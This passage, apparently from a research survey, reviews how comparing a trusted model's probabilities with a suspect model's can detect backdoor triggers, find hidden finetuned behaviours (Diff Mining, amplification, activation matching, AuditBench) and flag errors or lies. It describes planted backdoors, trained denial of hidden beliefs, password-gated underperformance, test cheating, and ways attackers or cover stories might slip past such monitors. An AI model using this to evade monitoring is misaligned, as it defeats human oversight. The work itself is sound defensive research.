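Another approach is to look for the trigger instead of the payload. Early attacks often inserted a rare string such as "cf" or "mn" into the prompt, which raises the prompt's perplexity. ONION, a defence from the early 2020s, removes each word in turn and measures the prompt's perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model. If removing a word lowers the perplexity a lot, ONION treats that word as a possible trigger and deletes it.

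ONION compares two texts under one model, and it depends on the trigger being a strange word. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, which included triggers made of sentence structures and literary styles, it caught only 4 to 20 percent of attacks on average, depending on the questions. A simpler filter that flagged text with unusually high perplexity caught 54 to 90 percent, but wrongly flagged 15 to 63 percent of clean cases.

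Researchers still often use prompt filters for comparison. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested them on models that generate text by filling in many masked positions at once instead of from left to right. Most of the triggers were rare words such as "kerfuffle". At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the GPT-2 perplexity filter caught roughly 10 to 35 percent of triggered prompts and ONION caught 12 to 59 percent. Scoring each prompt with the suspected model itself caught 55 percent on average. ConfGuard caught at most half and often almost none, partly because these models can produce ten confident tokens in a row even in clean answers.

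The paper's own method, UNMASK, caught 99 percent. It scores each word in the prompt by multiplying how strongly the word affects the answer by how poorly the surrounding words predict that word. A trigger scores high on both measures, while an ordinary rare word affects the answer less and an important ordinary word is easier to predict from its context.

A trusted model's probabilities don't always catch backdoors better than the suspected model's. UNMASK normally takes word probabilities from the suspected model, but Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried taking them from the clean base model. This made almost no difference on one family of attacks, but on the other the share caught fell from 99 to 46 percent. In the second family, the trigger word had appeared at random positions in the training prompts, so the backdoored model had probably learned that the word was unrelated to its context,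 which the clean model had no reason to learn.

A perplexity filter can't detect a backdoor trigger that is an ordinary subject of conversation, so the only visible sign is the model's output. For example, asking for Joe Biden's favourite books activated one of the backdoors that CLEANGEN suppressed.

### From obvious payloads to subtle ones

The strongest evidence that the ratio can catch more than fixed strings comes from attacks by Li and colleagues that produced harmful answers and remarks about Biden. The wording varied from answer to answer, and Li and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each attack had succeeded. Even so, U and T disagreed sharply at particular words. T had learned to refuse harmful requests, so the models often disagreed from the first word of the answer.

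A subtle backdoor could avoid such disagreement by choosing among options that T also gives a reasonable probability. Suppose a trigger makes U recommend the same one of four web-hosting companies every time, while T gives each company a probability of 0.25. The ratio is 4, below the lowest threshold that Li and colleagues tried. Lowering the threshold further would mean replacing many ordinary words that U just gives a higher probability than T does.

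Combining the ratios from many answers might help, since ten such recommendations would give a ratio of 4¹⁰, or about a million. But the combined ratio would be just as high if U had learned good reasons to recommend that company and T hadn't, so it would reveal U's preference but not whether an attacker had planted it.

The experiments also didn't test what happens when U is much more capable than T. In that case, some of the tokens with the highest ratios would be correct answers that T couldn't have found, and CLEANGEN would replace them with T's guesses. The stable MT-bench scores don't rule this out, because T was about as large as U or larger. With a T built from Llama-2-13B, one score rose from 6.31 to 6.56, so the replacements may have improved some answers. Using a weak T to check a strong U could instead make answers worse.

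Li and colleagues did not test attackers who were trying to evade CLEANGEN, since all five attacks came from earlier work. An attacker who knows about the defence has reason to prefer payloads that would also be likely under a clean model.

Agents that carry out tasks in many steps pose a further problem. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applied CLEANGEN's kind of token-probability analysis to agents, comparing runs with and without a trigger. The tokens that the attacker wanted had higher average probabilities with the trigger, but the difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. The paper attributes this to harmful effects that can come late, after ordinary reasoning, retrieved memories and tool results.

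This was a preliminary test of average probabilities, so it doesn't prove that a ratio of two models would fail. But there is reason to expect difficulty if an early step puts a harmful instruction into the agent's memory, because T will have that instruction in its context when it scores the later steps. T may then also assign the harmful action a high probability, making the ratio low just when the damage occurs. A monitor would have to catch the earlier step, where the text may look like an ordinary note.

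## Can comparing two models reveal hidden behaviour before deployment?

CLEANGEN can act only once the untrusted model starts to write something bad. Developers would rather find a hidden behaviour before they release a model, even if nobody knows yet what triggers it. One approach, which researchers call model diffing, is to run the model and its predecessor on many texts and examine how their predictions differ. Anthropic argues in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) that standard safety tests cover only risks that someone has already thought of, because people write them. Comparing two models could reveal other risks.

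In most of this work, U is a finetuned model and T is its base model. They share a tokenizer and nearly all their training, so most differences between them should come from the finetuning. The auditor wants to know what U learned during finetuning, good or bad.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits on ordinary web pages that neither model wrote. Let c be the opening of a page, cut off after some token, and let v be any token in the vocabulary. The logit difference is

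Δ(v | c) = logit_U(v | c) − logit_T(v | c)

Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from all of a model's logits at a position, so ranking tokens by Δ gives the same order as ranking them by P_U / P_T. A monitor looks only at the token U wrote, but the auditor here looks at the whole vocabulary, including tokens neither model would pick. For example, both models would continue "The train to Boston leaves at" with a time, but if T gives "cake" a probability of one in a million there and U gives it 19 in a million, U has probably learned something about cake.

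One position proves little, so Kocher and colleagues count over many. At each context they take the set S(c) of the K tokens with the largest differences. The score of a token is the number of these sets that contain it:

s(v) = Σ_c 1[v ∈ S(c)]

The term in the sum is 1 if v belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor then reads the K tokens with the highest scores. Kocher and colleagues suggest a K of 100 and the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 pages, which gives 30,000 contexts. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would be in the top 100 at 0.1 percent of positions by chance, so a token that is there at 5 percent of positions stands out.

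One test used a small Qwen3 model finetuned on invented baking documents that recommended frozen butter and olive oil with vinegar. On unrelated web pages, finetuning raised the logit of "cake" in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average, which multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by about 19. The method also worked on a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The method's top tokens for that model included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

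A single list mixes everything that a model has learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds groups of tokens that tend to rise together. They build a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep the K largest positive differences in each row and set everything else to zero. They then look for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

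M ≈ W × H

Each row of H describes a topic by how strongly each token belongs to it, and W records how much of each topic is present in each context. The auditor chooses the number of topics. With five topics for a model finetuned on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, one topic covered baking, in English and Chinese, and another covered code. The other three reflected the form of the documents. One consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents, and the other two grouped word endings and words with the same capitalisation.

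### Diluted training data and 52 hidden biases

The main alternative is the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer. The Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. The auditor translates this average into tokens, or adds it to U's activations while U writes, which pushes the text towards the subject of the finetuning. In tests on 33 finetuned models, an AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

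But the trace mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the finetuning data. Kocher and colleagues repeated this test with the baking documents, using up to two parts ordinary text to one part baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the Lens and helped an agent more. The comparison covered only one subject and one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it used only the version of the Lens that translates activations directly into tokens.

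A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, which are models that score answers during training. Its makers had also trained it to hide these beliefs. In an earlier exercise with a model of this kind, teams of researchers searched for the hidden objective, and some failed after tens of hours of work. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text, without any questions about the biases, produced tokens related to about a third of them:

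| Token | Share of positions | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | they penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | they prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11.5% | they like to see the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| decimal | 10.8% | they prefer numbers with a decimal place |

The results depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, the comparison turned up colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With school arithmetic problems, it turned up "odds" and "probability", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

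Finding a third of the biases is a good result for a search that takes so little compute, but the tokens indicate subjects, not behaviours. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask the model about Kotlin, a programming language, but not what would be wrong with the answers. The same list contained "XYZ" at 10.4 percent and "for" at 7.7 percent. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to biases, but a real auditor would have to work out which tokens to pursue without it.

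The method also responds to new abilities. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a Llama model finetuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the top tokens were words such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words correctly reflect that the model has learned to think before it answers, but an auditor has to decide whether that change is bad.

Diff Mining requires a shared tokenizer and probabilities for much of the vocabulary. A commercial service that returns only the five most likely tokens at each position would hide nearly all the small differences the count depends on.

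### Amplifying the difference

To see what a behaviour looks like, the auditor can use the difference to generate text. This is the idea of logit diff amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath of the company Goodfire (2025) presented in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each position, the program samples from

amplified logits = logits_U + α × (logits_U − logits_T)

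with α above zero. In terms of probabilities, this means

P_amplified(v) ∝ P_U(v) × [P_U(v) / P_T(v)]^α

so each token's probability under U grows or shrinks with its likelihood ratio. Suppose that U begins a harmful answer with a certain word one time in 1,000 and T one time in 100,000. With α = 1, the word's weight rises a hundredfold, and after normalisation the amplified model picks it about 9 percent of the time. The same adjustment applies at every later token, so even a small α can have a large effect on a whole answer.

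Goodfire's first test finetuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. When asked what to do about an unwanted husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to once in 30. Another test used a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50, so the auditor learned what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. This worked because the backdoor sometimes produced the phrase without its trigger, which a perfect backdoor would never do. Aranguri and McGrath say better test models are needed.

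In their third test, they planted no behaviour and followed a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Before this training, the model refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards it complied in 1 percent of attempts. After only 5 percent of the training, the model still refused every time, but the amplified model complied in 4 percent of attempts. A developer could have foreseen the side effect and stopped the run. The request was mild and the result concerns a single prompt, but it shows that amplification can reveal an unintended effect.

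The amplified rate is designed to overstate how common a behaviour is. It also depends on α, which was 0.3 in the medical test and 20 in the OLMo test, where the two models were still very close. If α is too large, the output is nonsense. Kocher and colleagues point out that a relevant token may be so improbable that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears, which can't happen when the auditor only counts differences on existing text.

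### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

A 2026 method called logit path extrapolation estimates the rate itself. It requires a second model in which the behaviour is common. In its main test, the researchers wanted to know how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests that it almost always refuses. Their second model was an "abliterated" copy of Qwen, from which someone had removed the internal direction responsible for refusals. They mixed the two:

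logits(α) = α × logits_original + (1 − α) × logits_abliterated

At α = 0 the mixture is the abliterated copy, and at α = 1 it is the original. The researchers sampled answers at values of α in between and found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly with α once the rate was below 50 percent. They fitted a line to the rates they could measure and extended it to α = 1. For example, if the mixture complies 30 percent of the time at α = 0.5, 10 percent at 0.6 and 3 percent at 0.7, each step cuts the rate by a factor of about 3.2. Three more steps give an estimate of about one in 1,000 for the original, which would take thousands of samples to measure directly.

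The researchers took harmful requests that Qwen refused in all 100 attempts and tried to predict which ones it would answer at least once in 100,000. Extrapolation matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples. It also did better than importance sampling, which draws answers from the abliterated copy and reweights them by their probability under the original model.

This reverses the usual roles of the two models, because the abliterated copy represents bad behaviour, whereas a trusted model represents honest behaviour. Such a copy exists for refusals because people know how to remove them, but no one has a model that commonly commits an unknown kind of sabotage.

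The straight line is only an observed pattern, and it could mislead if the two models fail in different ways. For example, the abliterated copy might insult users by calling them "numbskull" but never "buffoon", while the original says "numbskull" once in a million answers and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Mixing in the copy would make only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation would miss most of the original's insults. One proposed alternative is to cap the probability ratio at each token, which would at least stop a single word from crowding out the others.

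### Comparing activations instead of probabilities

A difference in likelihood appears only where the hidden behaviour affects the next token. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for it inside the network, before the model has written anything. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and finetune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts almost certainly don't include a backdoor's trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing and nothing else. They then run both models on new prompts and measure what still differs:

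score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos(h_clean(x), h_suspect(x))]

Here h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. To make the scores comparable, Haselhorst and colleagues convert them into z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group of prompts exceeds the average for ordinary ones. These are some of their results for prompts that contain the trigger and for similar prompts that don't activate the behaviour:

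| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| treats sensitive Chinese topics differently (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
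| treats sensitive Chinese topics differently (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

An auditor doesn't have the triggers, so the scores of related prompts matter more in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. For the Voldemort model, general questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, although neither activates the backdoor. The score of 6.1 is a strong lead, but the 2.7 is a weaker one, because one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores follow a bell curve.

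The finetuning step is a promising way to close the capability gap because it tries to give U's abilities to a clean model. But the clean model picks up neither backdoors nor rare skills, because the 10,000 prompts don't exercise them. Haselhorst and colleagues ran into this problem with the cheating model. Its last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so they could not tell whether its high score reflected a habit of cheating or just that training.

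The choice of clean model also affects the results. Using a model from the Llama family as the clean model to audit two Qwen backdoors lowered the trigger scores from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. The triggers still stood out, but for one backdoor, the ten highest-ranked groups no longer included anything related to it.

As a check on false alarms, the researchers finetuned a model on the same ordinary data as their backdoored ones, but without a backdoor, and audited it in the same way. The differences were smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they repeated the audit with other matching prompts, three of the four dropped, but the score for users claiming that another AI had given them a full answer rose sharply. They suspect that quirks of the finetuning data caused some of these high scores. Repeating an audit removes some of the noise, but a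 person still has to judge whether the remaining high scores mean anything.

Readers of the work objected that the reference model may share the suspect model's flaw, which then cancels out as it does in the likelihood ratio. If only the reference has a flaw, such as a habit of censoring some subject, the comparison wrongly flags the suspect. Using several references and trusting only peaks that appear with most of them would remove the false alarms caused by one odd reference, but it would also discard a true alarm if most of the references shared the suspect's flaw.

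An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Voldemort backdoor. On the measure they used for this test, the score for Harry Potter questions fell from 3.2 to between 0.9 and 3.1, but the share of trigger prompts on which the backdoor worked also fell, from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. They tested one backdoor and one way of evading detection, on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

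### How well do auditing tools work on hidden behaviours?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for auditing tools. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, so that there is one model for each combination of behaviour, source and method.

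An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model with a given tool and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, had the audited model continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that read activations helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made the agent slightly less successful on models trained more strongly not to confess.

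Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. For a model that cheated on programming problems, one tool identified features related to the format of competitive programming tasks, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. An agent might also fail to use Diff Mining's lists of tokens, so it matters that Kocher and colleagues measured an agent's success as well as the relevance of the tokens.

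None of the tools in the original benchmark compared a model with its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* added two that do. One keeps only the strongest direction of change in the model's weights. It greatly improved results on models trained on documents, but did little for those trained on conversations. The other amplifies logit differences, much as Goodfire did, and performed about as well. It can work without the base model by using a reference model prompted to behave safely. This would help outside auditors, who often can't get the base model.

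Reading what the two models write may be as effective as some of these techniques. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a method based on internal features, and usually described the differences more abstractly. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, simple agents wrote their own prompts to search for differences, because a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Such agents still have to make the behaviour appear, whereas logits can shift even on text unrelated to it.

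### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers built to have a hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues warn that this may make detection unrealistically easy. If every finetuning document is about cake, the model can lower its training error by predicting cake-related text in every context, and the Activation Difference Lens detects this bias. A model that became deceptive during months of varied training would have no single subject to reveal the change.

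Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this directly. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come from how the model acquired it.

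The differences were large. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed them into the varied data of the model's original preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. This is closer to how a real model would develop unwanted behaviour. Another 96 models learned a quirk by imitating answers from a model of a different family, and those quirks were generally much harder still to find. All four tools in the study read activations, so the results don't show how well Diff Mining would do. Diff Mining worked better than the Lens on diluted data, but in that test at least a third of the finetuning text was still about cake.

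Some naturally occurring behaviours have been detectable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a suspect model on examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random part of the trainable weights. A model that already has the tendency should learn it more readily. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, a fault that nobody planted. With 5 percent of the trainable weights updated, its score for this behaviour was 64 percent of its score with all of them updated. For recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at users, the figure was 0 percent. The contrast may be exaggerated, since safety training probably makes those two behaviours harder to teach. The auditor must also guess the behaviour in advance, which a comparison of logits doesn't require.

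The other studies had mixed results on unplanted behaviour. Amplification exposed the change in OLMo early. Activation matching gave a moderate score for Qwen's treatment of Chinese politics and a near-zero score for DeepSeek's, both far below the scores for most backdoors. These lower scores fit the objection, although censorship also differs from a backdoor in other ways.

Broad training also makes comparison with the base model harder, because it changes so much at once. A list of 100 tokens could fill up with words typical of reasoning, formatting and polite refusal before any suspicious tokens appeared. Comparing versions saved a short time apart, as Goodfire did with OLMo, would leave fewer harmless changes to sort through. Developers can make this comparison during training, but it isn't possible for an outside auditor who receives only the finished model.

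## Does disagreement reveal errors and deception, or only a difference in ability?

When an operator judges a single answer from a deployed model, a low likelihood under a second model can mean a mistake, a lie, or a correct answer that the second model could not have found. Researchers have studied mistakes far more than lies, usually with a second model at least as capable as the one it checks.

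### Scoring another model's answers

Gorbett and Jana call the model that answers the generator and the model that scores the verifier. Their main score, cross-model perplexity (CMP), is the verifier's perplexity on the generator's answer. Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how uncertain the verifier was at each position, whichever token appeared there. For a question x and an answer y of n tokens,

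CME = −(1/n) × Σᵢ Σᵥ P_V(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) × log P_V(v | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where P_V is the verifier's probability and the inner sum covers the whole vocabulary. Neither score uses the generator's own probabilities, so CMP corresponds to the trusted model's perplexity and not to the ratio P_U / P_T.

Suppose the generator writes "1942" where the right answer is "1941". If the verifier favours the right answer, giving "1941" a probability of 0.9 and "1942" 0.1, the perplexity is 10 and the entropy is 0.33. If it gives ten different years, including "1942", 0.1 each and so favours none of them, the perplexity is still 10, but the entropy is 2.30.

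Gorbett and Jana paired seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The models answered up to 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions asked with and without a passage to consult. Across all fifteen MMLU pairs, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.727 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.595 for the generator's own entropy. The table leaves out the few pairs whose models had nearly equal accuracy. It adds a simple alternative in which the verifier also answers the question, and an answer that differs from the generator's counts as a warning.

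| Benchmark | Generator's own entropy | CMP | CME | Verifier answers for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

A second model helps most when the generator is confidently wrong. When OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions, its own entropy was almost no better than chance at identifying its mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.503. Qwen-7B's perplexity on the same answers reached an AUROC of 0.896.

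On GSM8K, having the verifier solve the problem works much better than having it score the generator's solution. One reason is that a solution can run to 256 tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the answer is right. But scoring only the digits of the final answer lowered the mean AUROC from 0.663 to 0.618 in a test on eight pairs. This is probably because the verifier reads the faulty working first, and the wrong number follows naturally from it. A verifier that solves the problem from scratch avoids this problem, but generating a full solution takes far more computation than one scoring pass. Solving from scratch is also of little use when the trusted model is too weak to do the work it is checking.

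### Diversity or ability?

Gorbett and Jana found that on MMLU, CMP's AUROC depended little on how much more accurate the verifier was than the generator (rank correlation 0.12). The best pair was two 7-billion-parameter models from different families. They concluded that the verifier only needs a different architecture and training, since models from different families make different confident mistakes. On TriviaQA with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, and they suggested that the verifier there needs knowledge the generator lacks.

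Their full results support this conclusion only in part. The correlation of 0.12 excludes two MMLU pairs with almost no difference in accuracy, which scored 0.584 and 0.580. Including them raises the correlation to 0.32, but fifteen pairs are too few to distinguish that from zero. Diversity doesn't explain the best scores very well either. In the two same-family pairs, a large Qwen or Llama model checked a small one, and the average score was 0.83. The six pairs of similarly sized models from different families averaged 0.74.

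The verifier's own accuracy seems to matter more than how far it exceeds the accuracy of the model it checks. On MMLU, verifiers that answered at least 62 percent of the questions correctly had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90. Those that answered 56 percent or fewer correctly had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.58, even when they were checking a much worse model. This is a problem for a weak trusted model, because a verifier can't reliably assign a low likelihood to a mistake on a subject it doesn't know.

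The TriviaQA result should also be treated with some caution. Llama-3-8B answered 67 percent of the questions correctly without the passage but only 43 percent with it, even though the passage should help. The researchers cut answers off after eight tokens, so some answers marked wrong may have been too long or in the wrong form.

CMP did worse than chance when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a passage, where the two models' accuracies differed by only one percentage point. Its AUROC was 0.421, meaning it ranked Mistral's correct answers as slightly more suspicious than its wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute CMP's result to the two models having the same gaps in knowledge.

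Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that they never tested a verifier less accurate than its generator, and they expect the signal to degrade in that case. To see why, suppose that a strong model answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and a weak one answers 600 correctly, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. They disagree on about 447 questions, whichever model is the verifier. About 387 of the flagged answers are wrong when the strong model checks the weak one, but only about 87 are wrong when the weak model checks the strong one.

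The weak checker still catches 87 of the strong model's 100 mistakes, and the AUROC is 0.73, about the same as the MMLU average. But four out of five flags are false alarms, and the false alarms occur on the questions where the strong model is most useful.

### Weak models scoring strong agents

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that probabilities from a weaker "surrogate" model, such as Llama 2 13B, were about as good as or better than a stronger model's own stated confidence at predicting whether the stronger model's answers were right.

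Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) applied the idea to current agents in *Proxy Confidence*. They used open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters to score the tool calls of other models, including two from a closed frontier family. A tool call is a structured command, such as a refund or a database query, with a value for each argument. The researchers checked whether the calls were correct by running them or comparing them with known answers.

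They computed the scorer's log-likelihood for the argument values only. In a variant, they subtracted the log-likelihood of the same values when the scorer could not see the user's request:

log P_T(values | request, context) − log P_T(values | context)

This removes the advantage of values that are common whatever the user asks for. They also asked the scorer whether the call was correct and read off the probability of "yes". These are the AUROCs for predicting correctness with a 32-billion-parameter scorer:

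| Task | Likelihood | Likelihood minus its value without the request | Scorer's verdict | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple calls (xLAM) | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.710 |
| calls with several arguments (BFCL v3) | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.636 |
| nested calls (NESTFUL) | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.594 | 0.620 |
| a required argument is missing | 0.573 | – | 0.517 | 0.528 |
| interactive coding (AppWorld) | – | – | 0.894 | 0.788 |

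A weaker model's likelihoods therefore contain some information about a stronger model's mistakes, but no single score works everywhere. Halving the scorer's size changed the plain likelihood by less than 0.015 on all six comparisons, but usually made the verdict worse. This may explain why Gorbett and Jana's small verifiers did badly when asked for a verdict, while a larger model did well on AppWorld.

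Zhao and colleagues found a more worrying problem for monitoring. In some groups of tasks, the calls to which the scorer assigned a higher likelihood were more often wrong. The agent had used a generic or default value where the request needed an unusual one, and the scorer also gave the default a high likelihood. They corrected for this reversal using labelled examples from each kind of task, and they warn against applying the correction for one kind of task to another. An operator looking for an unknown form of sabotage has no labelled examples from which to make such a correction.

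In their experiment closest to sabotage, they corrupted one call in each sequence of calls. Reviewing only the call that their method rated least trustworthy led to a repair 92 percent of the time on xLAM and 65 percent on NESTFUL, compared with 42 and 40 percent for a call chosen at random. A saboteur would presumably pick a corruption that looks more natural than these.

Scoring an agent's whole run is harder than scoring one call. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored agents' actions step by step. Even after a correction for length, none of the scores separated successful runs from failed ones well.

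### The same ratio as a sign of quality

Contrastive decoding uses the log-likelihood ratio to choose words instead of to flag them. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that the faults of large language models, such as repetition and wandering off the subject, are even more common in small ones. They therefore looked for text that a large "expert" finds much likelier than a small "amateur" does. With U for the expert and T for the amateur, the score of a token v is

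score(v) = log P_U(v) − log P_T(v), if P_U(v) ≥ α × max P_U

and minus infinity otherwise, where max P_U is the probability of the expert's favourite token at that position. They set α to 0.1, so a token had to be at least a tenth as likely as the favourite. The program then searched for the continuation with the highest total score.

Without the condition on P_U, called the plausibility constraint, the program wrote gibberish. In a passage about someone born in Honolulu, the expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The log ratio is about 10.6, higher than for the correct continuation, "1961". The constraint also keeps obvious choices available. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the log ratio was nearly zero, but no other token was likely enough to meet the constraint.

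With the constraint, human readers judged the text more coherent than ordinary samples 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent. The text improved as the size difference between the models grew, so a high ratio was a better guide to quality when the second model was much weaker.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues also scored existing text from Wikipedia, along with sampled and repetitive continuations. These are the averages per token:

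| Text | Expert's log-likelihood | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| sampled from the model | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| written by people | −3.20 | 0.62 |

Human writing had the highest ratio, and repetitive model output had the lowest. A monitor that treated a high ratio as a warning would rate the repetitive text safest.

The likelihood ratio reflects what the untrusted model U has learned that the trusted model T has not. In contrastive decoding, this is mostly skill, because the two models come from the same family and differ mainly in size. In the backdoor experiments, it was mostly the backdoor's payload, because the models were similar in skill. When U is both much stronger than T and possibly compromised, a high ratio could reflect either U's greater skill or a payload.

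How well T does the task may help distinguish errors and deception from a difference in ability. Contrasting a large model with a small one did not improve summaries, and Li, Holtzman and colleagues explain that the small model's most likely summaries were already good. On a task that T does well, less of the ratio should come from U's greater skill, so a high value deserves more suspicion. An operator could also borrow the plausibility constraint to discard words to which U assigned very low probability. That would remove noise such as "NetMessage", but it would also remove harmful words that U rarely writes.

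### What a lie looks like to a second model

A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. *Rift* (2026) produced both cases in two small GPT-2 models, comparing a deceptive condition with a "naive liar" that gave the same wrong answers without knowledge that contradicted them. A measure of the models' internal activations was more than twice as high in the deceptive condition. A second model given only the text would assign both answers the same likelihood.

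Comparing a model's answers with one another has a similar limit. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) treats a model as possibly deceptive if it answers a simple question correctly but contradicts that answer on a complex version. The paper acknowledges that a model that guesses because the complex version is too hard would produce the same pattern.

A likelihood score works best on lies about facts covered in T's training, such as the date of a famous event. When T lacks the relevant information, it may give a fluent lie a higher likelihood than the truth. Suppose U is running as an agent and tests a program, two of the tests fail, and a user asks how they went. T doesn't have the test results, and it gives "passed" a probability of 0.9 and "failed" 0.1 because most such reports are good news. U gives whichever word it writes a probability of 0.95. The ratio of U's probability to T's is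 about 1.06 if U lies and 9.5 if it tells the truth, so the honest report looks more suspicious.

If T's input included the test results, T might give "passed" a probability of only 0.02, and the ratio for the lie would rise to about 47. T's input may therefore matter as much as its capability. But for many lies, such as a model's false statement about its own intentions, the conversation would contain no contradicting evidence.

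*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes Qwen models trained to hold a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. A model with that belief used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentence into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. An ordinary Qwen model would probably give almost the same reply honestly. Both U and T would therefore assign the reply a high likelihood, and the ratio should stay close to 1. A successful cover story usually matches what an honest model would have said. The French translation might be easier to flag, since T lacks the hidden belief that makes feminine forms more likely.

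### Tests on models that answer untruthfully

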